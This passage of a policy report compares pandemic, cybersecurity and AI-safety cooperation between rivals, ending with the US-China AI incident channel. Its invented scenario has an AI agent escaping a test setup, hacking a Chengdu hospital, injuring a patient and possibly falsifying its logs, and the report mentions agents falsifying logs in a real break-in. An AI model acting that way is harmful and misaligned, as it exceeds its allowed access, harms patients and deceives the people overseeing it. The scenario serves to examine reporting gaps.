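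The 24 hours in the third step start when officials have assessed the event, not when the first patient falls ill. If a hospital is slow to report, or local officials keep bad news from the national government, weeks can pass before the 24 hours begin.

#### The first weeks of Covid-19

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed a group of patients with unexplained pneumonia. WHO's office in China learned of them on 31 December from a statement on the city health authority's website. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day, received details on 3 January and alerted other governments on 5 January. Alerting other governments therefore worked better than notifying WHO, which found out from a public website.

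Much of the important information came later. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but other countries did not get the sequence until a Shanghai team published it on 11 January, apparently without official permission. Chinese officials publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's expert committee was divided when it met two days later, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. By then the virus had reached 18 other countries.

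China was responsible for only part of the delay. An independent panel, set up at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. It also found that many governments wasted February 2020 waiting to see what would happen, although they had already been warned.

Governments also have a reason not to report outbreaks, because other countries may respond with travel restrictions that hurt tourism and exports. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations nevertheless count likely travel restrictions as a reason to notify WHO.

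The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing could have the same problem. If one government expects the other to respond to an honest report with new sanctions, it will be tempted to keep assessing the incident for as long as possible. WHO's ability to act on news reports suggests a partial remedy, which is to let either government ask about an incident and require the other to answer quickly.

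Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and created a committee to help countries carry out the regulations. They also required each country to name a national authority to oversee the regulations. But they did not introduce inspectors or penalties, and the 24-hour deadline for reporting an event still starts only once a country has assessed it. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty.

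### The Pandemic Agreement and American withdrawal

WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogens, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of viruses that might cause a pandemic. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from this material. The main agreement envisages participating manufacturers making 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

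This would deal with part of the problem South Africa faced. A country that reported a new virus might still suffer travel bans, but it would have a better chance of getting the vaccine.

The negotiators disagree about how to make companies share vaccines in return for pathogen data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to use the genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving any vaccine. Their concern seems justified, because WHO can hardly ask a company for vaccines if it doesn't know that the company used the sequence. But requiring registration and contracts could slow research in the first days of an outbreak, unless scientists could register in advance.

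In September 2026 the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should handle them. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In November the French ambassador Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The governments now aim to have the annex ready for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). Even if they succeed, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, which would be more than seven years after Covid-19 began.

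The United States will probably not be one of them. Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he accused WHO of mishandling Covid-19 and failing to stay independent of its members' political influence. He also complained that China paid much less than the United States despite having a far larger population. The order also ended American participation in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement.

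When the United States left WHO, it gave up its vote on the Pandemic Agreement's annex, and WHO lost its largest funder. The agreement is also likely to secure less vaccine, because several leading manufacturers are American and the US government won't require them to take part. They could still sign contracts with WHO voluntarily, perhaps in return for early access to pathogen samples.

The withdrawal may not be permanent. The Soviet Union also left WHO, and within a few years of returning it proposed eradicating smallpox. But almost nothing came of the 1953 eradication proposal while the Soviet Union was absent and the United States was unwilling to pay.

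### Where each arrangement stands on the five steps

Most of these arrangements combine several of the steps from sharing information to binding limits with checks.

| Arrangement | Forms of cooperation | What happened between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Shared information and joint research (steps 1 and 4), plus vaccine, money and outside checks | The United States and the Soviet Union both contributed, and the campaign succeeded |
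| Biological Weapons Convention | A shared norm (step 3) and a binding limit, but without the checks that step 5 requires | The norm survived in public, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the limit |
| International Health Regulations | Warning of incidents (step 2), as a legal duty | The warning about Covid-19 came late and in pieces |
| Pandemic Agreement | Shared samples and data (step 1) in exchange for vaccines | Not yet in force, and the United States has left the talks |

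Rivals cooperated best on sharing information and joint research, at least against smallpox, where both sides wanted the same result and could do most of the work separately. Warnings and norms had mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention's binding limit failed with the Soviet Union, but the convention had no inspectors, so it was not a full test of binding limits with checks. The START treaties did have inspectors, and they show that rivals can accept such limits on some weapons.

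The smallpox commissions are weaker evidence that AI inspections would work, because they looked for a disease that every government wanted to eradicate. Inspectors of AI laboratories would examine technology that the American and Chinese governments both want to keep.

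## What cybersecurity cooperation has achieved

Cybersecurity is in one respect a closer comparison for AI than smallpox, because many governments break into foreign computers and intend to continue, whereas no government wanted smallpox to spread. Engineers and police have still cooperated well across borders against malicious software and the criminals who use it. Diplomats have also agreed on some rules for governments, but these don't cover most of what the major powers' spies and armed forces do.

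### Response teams and lists of flaws

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The US government responded by funding a team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of such attacks and tell people how to stop them. Most countries now have a computer emergency response team of this kind. If a Brazilian bank is attacked from a server in Poland, the Brazilian team can write directly to the Polish one, without involving either foreign ministry, and the Polish team knows whom to ask to disconnect the server. An association called FIRST, founded in 1990, puts the teams in touch. It has hundreds of members in more than 100 countries, including China's national team.

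Response teams can work with rivals because each team decides what to share and both usually want the attack to stop. Politics can still interrupt this cooperation, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Poor countries often lack skilled cybersecurity teams, and criminals can use those countries' networks to attack others. In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025), Joe Devanny of King's College London describes helping these countries as arguably the greatest tangible achievement of cyber diplomacy, but adds that the United States and Britain are cutting their programmes. Security teams need steady funding because they have to be on call every night. However, FIRST's representative told a UN meeting in July 2026 that donors often pay only for short projects (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of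 the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

Engineers also share lists of software flaws. The best known, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), has given each publicly known flaw its own number since 1999, so that a hospital in Kenya and a software company in California know they are discussing the same one. The US government pays for CVE and anyone can use it, which makes it a public good that one country supplies to the rest. The arrangement is fragile, and in April 2025 the US contract for running CVE came within hours of lapsing.

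Sharing information about software flaws with a rival is harder, because the rival can use a flaw to break into systems before it is repaired. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of online services. Alibaba Cloud told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, and users everywhere benefited from the repair. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not informed them promptly. A Chinese rule that took effect in September 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Western researchers worry that Chinese intelligence agencies see these reports before the flaws are fixed.

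### Police operations

LockBit was a criminal group that rented out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In February 2024 British police and the FBI, with agencies from eight other countries, took over LockBit's website, seized 34 servers and froze about 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Three months later Britain's National Crime Agency reported that LockBit attacks in the United Kingdom had fallen by 73% and that the number of criminals actively using the software had dropped from 194 to 69.

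These figures come from the agency that led the operation. Some of those criminals probably moved to other groups, and LockBit released a new version of its software in 2025. The United States has charged its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian citizen, but can't arrest him while he stays in Russia. The operation did real damage to one group, but police could seize servers only in countries willing to help.

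Russia has helped at least once. In January 2022 its security service raided 14 suspected members of another ransomware group, REvil, and said it was acting on an American request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon ended. Rivals can therefore cooperate even against criminals whom one of them usually tolerates, but their cooperation depends heavily on their wider relations.

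### Two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, gives police a legal way to request evidence from foreign servers. Its parties agree to treat the same acts as crimes, such as breaking into a computer, and to preserve data quickly at one another's request. Each also keeps a contact point available 24 hours a day. The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party, but China and Russia are not. A newer protocol on electronic evidence had 48 signatories but only four parties, one short of the five it needs to take effect.

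Russia wanted a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Seventy-two states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, as Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 78 signatories by mid-July 2026, including China, Russia and the European Union, and 95 by the end of September, with India and Canada among the additions.

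The database lists only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and the treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th. All three countries opted out of the clause that allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. The United States has not signed, and the State Department told The Record at the time of the Hanoi ceremony that it "continues to review the treaty". The United States therefore belongs to one cybercrime treaty, while Russia and China have signed the other, and neither treaty yet binds all three countries.

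Besides hacking, the UN treaty covers electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that a government with harsh laws against dissent could use the treaty to seek a critic's emails from abroad, although the country receiving the request may refuse.

China and Russia already want to add more offences. China's proposal would have countries make it a crime to use AI to spread false information intentionally. Russia's would cover extremism and any other intentional act that uses computers and causes substantial harm. The British government first wants proof that existing treaties leave a gap, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). This seems sensible, since fraud is already a crime whether or not the swindler uses AI. The dispute also shows how easily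 a treaty about a technology can end up restricting speech.

### The UN norms

Cybercrime treaties cover criminals, while separate talks about how governments should behave began in 1998, when Russia proposed a binding agreement. According to *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025), the UN convened six groups of government experts between 2004 and 2021, and four of them agreed on a report. The group that reported in 2015 produced 11 norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. The norms are voluntary, and nobody can enforce them.

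Eight of the norms recommend good conduct, such as helping a country under attack and reporting software flaws responsibly. The other three tell states what not to do:

- They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for harmful cyber activity.
- They should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law.
- They should not harm another country's emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack.

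After a fifth expert group failed to agree in 2017, the United States and Russia sponsored rival resolutions, and the UN ran two parallel sets of talks for two years. A working group open to all members then met from 2021 to July 2025, reaffirming the 11 norms but adding none. A checklist for putting the norms into practice had wide support, but negotiators left it out of the final report as part of a compromise, as Allison Pytlak explains in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. They also removed a paragraph suggesting that states are responsible for proxies who operate from their territory. The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda* says that Beijing had sidelined proposals to make states more accountable.

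The working group's most practical product is a directory of contact points, so that a government that suspects an attack from abroad can find the right official to call. It is a confidence-building measure, meant to prevent misunderstandings. The directory opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, and UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* says that more than 120 have since joined. In a July 2026 statement from its diplomatic service, EEAS, the EU describes the directory as a tool for states with no other direct means of contact. A small country may well find it useful, but neither the directory nor the AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing can ensure that officials will answer a call or tell the truth.

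#### The Global Mechanism

The working group also created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Its first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should help the chair lead its work, Digital Watch reports in *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. A full meeting in July went more smoothly, with 324 statements in five days, but it settled little of substance. Russia again asked for binding agreements, according to the Russian association NAIIS in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). China promoted a principle of "digital sovereignty", which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026).

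Two smaller groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. One will cover the whole range of topics, and the other will cover help for countries with weak defences. The chair told delegates in July that these groups had no template to follow and asked them not to negotiate every word. Decisions still need consensus. Any state can also object to the participation of a company or research group that lacks UN consultative status. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) criticises an "unprecedented number" of such objections. Excluding private companies is a serious loss because they own most of the networks and often notice attacks first.

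Devanny thinks the norms have achieved very little. He calls them obvious and says that states routinely flout them, and he points out that cybercrime has grown since governments agreed not to tolerate it at home. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, replies that the norms give governments a common language. France, for example, cited violations of the norms when it first publicly blamed another state for a cyberattack. Both can be right, because a government needs an agreed standard to accuse another of misconduct, but the accusation alone may not change anything.

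### Why the talks left out espionage and attack

James Lewis, a former American diplomat, argues in RUSI's *UN Norms* that negotiators took the most important problems "off the table". They dealt with offensive operations only in general terms and did not discuss espionage. He thinks this made agreement possible, since no major power is willing to give up either activity.

The United States thought it was ahead and did not want binding rules to limit its freedom to operate, according to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, while Russia and China wanted a treaty largely to constrain American capabilities. Russia and China also resisted direct references to the laws of war, arguing that these would legitimise conflict in cyberspace. Lewis finds their position absurd, given their own conduct, but notes that some Western governments were content with a deadlock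 that left them free to act.

Devanny quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel, who wrote that the real difficulty is "that every government disagrees internally". For example, diplomats may want a rule that their own intelligence agency would never follow.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if every government were willing. Inspectors can count missiles, but a cyber weapon is code that someone can copy in seconds. It often works only while the target doesn't know about it, so a government that declared its tools would lose many of them. Lewis considers outside verification technically difficult and politically unacceptable. He also thinks governments lack the fear that would push them to agree. Washington and Moscow began serious arms talks after the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly led to nuclear war, and no cyberattack has frightened governments in the same way.

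### The 2015 US-China pledge

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing commercial advantage" to its companies. This covered only theft for commercial gain. A Chinese spy could still steal the plans of an American fighter jet for the air force without breaking the promise, but not the design of a wind turbine for a Chinese manufacturer. The word "knowingly" also made it easier for a government to disown hackers who worked for themselves. The leaders of the G20 countries endorsed a similar rule soon afterwards.

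The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the security company FireEye. FireEye had tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. In early 2013 these groups were active inside about 60 victims' networks in a single month. By May 2016 the monthly number had fallen by roughly 90%, to fewer than ten.

The pledge probably did not cause most of this decline. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped soldiers from hacking for private profit. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions. FireEye treated the pledge as one event among these changes rather than a turning point. The threat of sanctions may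 have led to both the pledge and part of the fall in hacking.

The figures are also limited because FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, and it included both commercial and military ones. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. One Chinese group broke into companies that manage other firms' computers and reached many clients through each of them, so a single intrusion could replace dozens of separate ones.

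Lewis writes that the pledge "collapsed after a few months" as Chinese hackers resumed commercial theft without American objection. The evidence only partly supports this:

- In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies. The first came the day after the pledge.
- According to an American indictment, employees of a Chinese security company stole files from Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment, between December 2015 and March 2016. Prosecutors did not say that the Chinese government had ordered the theft.
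- In their public threat assessments for 2017 and 2018, American intelligence agencies still described the volume of Chinese cyber activity as significantly lower than before the pledge.
- In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.
- In December 2018 the United States charged two men with stealing commercial secrets on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Several allies joined in the criticism.

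Some commercial theft therefore continued from the start, and Lewis is right if a single violation counts as collapse. But the volume seems to have stayed low for about two years, and the two governments reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017. The United States did not make clear official accusations until more than three years after the original pledge, when the trade war had already begun and it was too late to save the agreement.

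Lewis's account of the cause is more convincing than his date. He says both governments accepted spying on companies for national security, but China argued that building up its technology was a matter of national security. On that reading, stealing the wind turbine design could be legitimate. The pledge had no definition to settle the question and nobody to rule on it. A promise about AI that depended on a developer's or government's intent would be open to the same argument.

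### Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure

In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into the computers of energy, water, transport and communications companies. Because the group had stolen little of obvious intelligence value, the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. They also concluded that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. At the UN a year later, the American delegate accused China of pre-positioning itself in infrastructure to "deter U.S. action" and "induce societal panic". China's delegate asked whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same anywhere. The question was fair, since the *New York Times* had reported in 2019 that American forces had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid.

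Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It collected records of who called whom and, in some cases, listened to the calls of people in politics. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published technical advice on finding and removing the intruders. China denies responsibility for both groups.

China's Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon campaigns are better evidence that the norms cover little than that governments readily break them. Salt Typhoon was espionage, which the norms don't forbid. Volt Typhoon is a closer case, because the norm on infrastructure concerns operations that damage it or interfere with its use, and an intruder who is only waiting has arguably done neither. As far as anyone has shown, China has not used its access to cut off American power or water. The norm may have contributed to this restraint, but fear of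 American retaliation would explain it just as well.

To close the gap, Lewis proposes a new norm under which states would promise not to place malware in one another's infrastructure in peacetime. This promise would be unusually easy to check in one respect, because each country could search its own networks instead of sending inspectors abroad. But Volt Typhoon's victims took up to five years to find it, so a government that found nothing could still have missed an intrusion.

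## What governments have agreed on AI safety so far

Governments began negotiating about AI safety only in 2023, and nearly everything they have agreed is voluntary. The agreements with the most members commit them to very little, and the more demanding ones tend to leave out either the United States or China. Since 2024, those two countries have made a few promises directly to each other.

### The summits

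The Bletchley meeting of November 2023 began a series of AI summits whose focus gradually shifted from safety to economic opportunity. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign its ministerial statement. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made more specific promises there. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, and nobody can punish a company that ignores its own limit.

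In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

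Both countries have therefore accepted the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but they have not both accepted the Seoul text or the Paris text. Neither the Bletchley text nor the New Delhi text requires them to take any specific action.

### The safety institutes

The AI safety institutes have done more practical work, but China has not taken part. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, ability in several languages, and a tendency to invent answers that a supplied text did not support. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, including whether they would leak private information.

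The testers found that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the result. This matters for a treaty because if institutes from friendly countries can get different scores for a model anyone can download, American and Chinese institutes would struggle to accept each other's results on models they couldn't both examine.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. It also describes the work accurately, since the network compares ways of measuring models and has no power over their developers.

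### The European convention and the UN bodies

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. The parties promise to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Governments also have some choice about how they apply it to private companies. A conference of the parties reviews their reports, but the treaty provides no inspectors. President Biden's administration signed for the United States, but the treaty's terms do not bind the country unless it ratifies.

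The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence every year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all member states discuss how to govern AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials considered the panel an overreach by the UN, although it has no power to impose policies.

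### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China have sometimes supported each other's AI proposals at the UN, although their direct talks were less friendly. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who was in charge of North American affairs at the Chinese foreign ministry, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and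 semiconductors. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

The talks probably stalled because each government wanted to discuss something that the other did not want to negotiate. The Americans treated export controls as a matter of national security and wanted to talk about dangerous uses of AI, while China saw the controls as the main problem. China also sent a diplomat responsible for relations with America, which suggests that it saw the meeting more as part of the wider relationship than as a technical exchange. There was no further round before Biden left office eight months later.

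At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words. Newspapers had predicted a pledge on military AI before the presidents' meeting a year earlier, but none had appeared.

The nuclear statement required little of either side, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also leaves a large gap, because a leader could follow bad advice from an AI system without breaking the promise. For example, a system might wrongly warn a president that missiles are on their way and recommend firing back within ten minutes. If the president agreed, a human would still have made the decision. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise. The statement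 is mostly useful as a public standard that a future leader would find embarrassing to abandon.

### From Beijing to Washington

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that they signed nothing on AI and that China was still not receiving the American chips licensed for sale to it. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, saying the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

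The two governments described that summit differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that "Washington came away advertising deals" while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both governments used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments had added "respect" before "fairness", presumably as a small concession to Beijing, which has long asked Washington for respect.

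The promised talks took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls them the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they were the first only of Trump's presidency. Just before the summit, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but said the presidents might cooperate on AI's worst dangers, which is roughly what happened.

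#### The two accounts of the September agreement

The United States and China have separately published promises to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American text. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), agrees with it in substance. Because each government published its own text, neither can easily deny having made the promise.

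The White House announced that the United States and China would both call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", but in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American choice and was open to further discussion. Because Beijing didn't confirm the agreement, there is reason to treat American claims about the later meeting with care.

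According to China's list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This may matter for AI, because if an accident with an AI agent looked like the start of an attack, officers on both sides might need to talk to each other before civilian officials had worked out what happened.

Trump set limits on the cooperation almost immediately. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years and said of sharing the technology, "I'm not looking to open it up." An incident channel is compatible with that position, but exchanging testing methods, which Treasury Secretary Bessent expected from the dialogue, would require at least some openness.

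### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, American officials claimed two further agreements on AI. Neither appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account in English.

#### The joint guardrails

In Shenzhen, Trump had welcomed minimal safeguards without defining them. Back in Washington on 20 November, he went further, saying that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not describe the guardrails, give a timetable or explain how they would apply in either country.

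This was still a change for a president who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. KJZZ reports that a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, which may have made the subject more urgent for him. But he announced only an intention to reach an agreement, so the report that the two countries have agreed on guardrails is overstated.

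Xinhua's wording supports this reading. It reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but on AI it reports only Xi's own appeal for coordination. If Beijing had regarded guardrails as settled, it could easily have listed them with the action plan.

However, Beijing's silence is not a denial. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that the Chinese account also left out the trade truce, which certainly exists. Chinese officials may prefer not to publicise a promise until they know what it means.

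#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific, but he describes the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

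If a commander orders 500 drones to attack and lets them choose their own targets for the next six hours, the narrower rule permits it because a human launched the operation. The broader rule would require a human to take part in each choice of target, or at least in many of them. That would greatly restrict the armed forces of both countries, which are developing autonomous weapons. The narrower rule would hardly restrict them, since generals are unlikely to let a machine start a war anyway.

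VOA found no written statement of the understanding. The 2024 nuclear promise is therefore firmer, although it covers much less. The new understanding is best described as an American account of a conversation until Beijing confirms it and the term "involved" is defined.

#### The November exchange and the G20

The September agreement called for another exchange on AI in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Korea Times took the planned exchange to mean the presidents' meeting. If so, the exchange was only part of a conversation in which the two leaders had many other subjects to discuss. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

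Trump and Xi are expected to meet in December at the G20 summit in Florida, which would be their fourth meeting this year. The meeting would be a natural occasion to put the guardrails and the military understanding in writing. Some analysts doubt Beijing is in a hurry. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan thinks Xi's aim has been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

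Tensions in the wider US-China relationship could also disrupt the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and quotes analysts who expect Beijing to respond to new American restrictions with its own. Police cooperation with Russia against ransomware ended when relations collapsed, and the AI dialogue is much less established than police cooperation.

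### An invented incident, step by step

The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements, and a hypothetical case can illustrate its use. On a Monday evening, a company in California is testing an AI agent that looks for software flaws. A setup mistake gives the agent access to the internet. It breaks into a supplier of medical software and disables patient records at a hospital in Chengdu, where it is already Tuesday morning. Doctors postpone operations, and one patient is badly hurt.

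1. **Detection.** The hospital notices at once that its records are gone but has no idea why. The company notices only if someone is watching the agent's connections, and the agent may have falsified its logs, as agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to watch for unintended hacking. *The two governments have no agreed rule on what developers must monitor.*
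2. **Reports to each government.** Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, the hospital must report a serious incident within one hour if it counts as critical infrastructure, and within four hours otherwise. The company has longer. California's law on frontier AI gives it 24 hours after discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical incidents. The law covers only developers of very large models, and the state may pass a report on to Washington but doesn't have to. *The two governments have no agreed rule on when a company must report.*
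3. **The threshold.** Suppose the company tells the White House on Tuesday morning. Officials there must decide whether one hospital is serious enough for a warning. They may also wonder whether an admission would expose the company to lawsuits or the country to retaliation. As Berkowitz reported in September, it is unclear which incidents would qualify. *There is no publicly agreed rule.*
4. **The call.** Washington decides to warn Beijing. It is now late at night in China, so the answer depends on whether anyone is on duty. The UN's cyber directory shows that governments can at least exchange names in advance. *The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist, but have published no rule on who answers it or how soon.*
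5. **The reply.** Beijing may thank the Americans, ask for technical details or say nothing. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A useful reply would tell the company which systems the agent had reached, so that it could help to stop the damage. But Chinese officials might not want to describe a hospital's network to the country whose agent had just broken into it. *There is no publicly agreed rule on whether to reply, what to share or whether to hold back from retaliation in the meantime.*

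Better phone links between the two governments would not solve the timing problem in the second step. Chinese officials could know about the damage by Tuesday lunchtime and trace the attack to American computers soon afterwards, but the US government might not hear from the company until Wednesday, Chinese time. For most of a day, Chinese officials would have evidence of an American attack and no explanation, even if every American involved was obeying the law.

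The country that suffers an incident will often learn of it before the country that caused it. Beijing might therefore use the channel mostly to ask questions, as WHO does about outbreaks. To answer, American officials would need a contact at every large AI company who could check quickly whether an agent was missing. They could arrange these contacts without Beijing's consent, but both governments would have to agree on a deadline for replying.

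### Where the agreements stand on the five steps

| Agreement | Form of cooperation | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and New Delhi declarations | Broad shared principles (step 3) | Both endorsed them |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Broad shared principles (step 3) | The United States signed, China did not |
| Paris statement | Broad shared principles (step 3) | China signed, the United States did not |
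| Network of safety institutes | Shared information and joint research (steps 1 and 4) | The United States is a member, China is not |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding duties without inspectors (part of step 5) | The United States signed, China has not |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Shared information (step 1) | China supports a UN role, the United States opposed the panel |
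| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | A shared norm (step 3) | Both confirmed it in writing |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Shared information (step 1) | Both confirmed it in writing |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Warning of incidents (step 2) | Both confirmed it in writing, without operating rules |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | A shared norm (step 3) | Claimed by American officials only |
| Joint guardrails, 2026 | Unknown | Announced by Trump, with no content |

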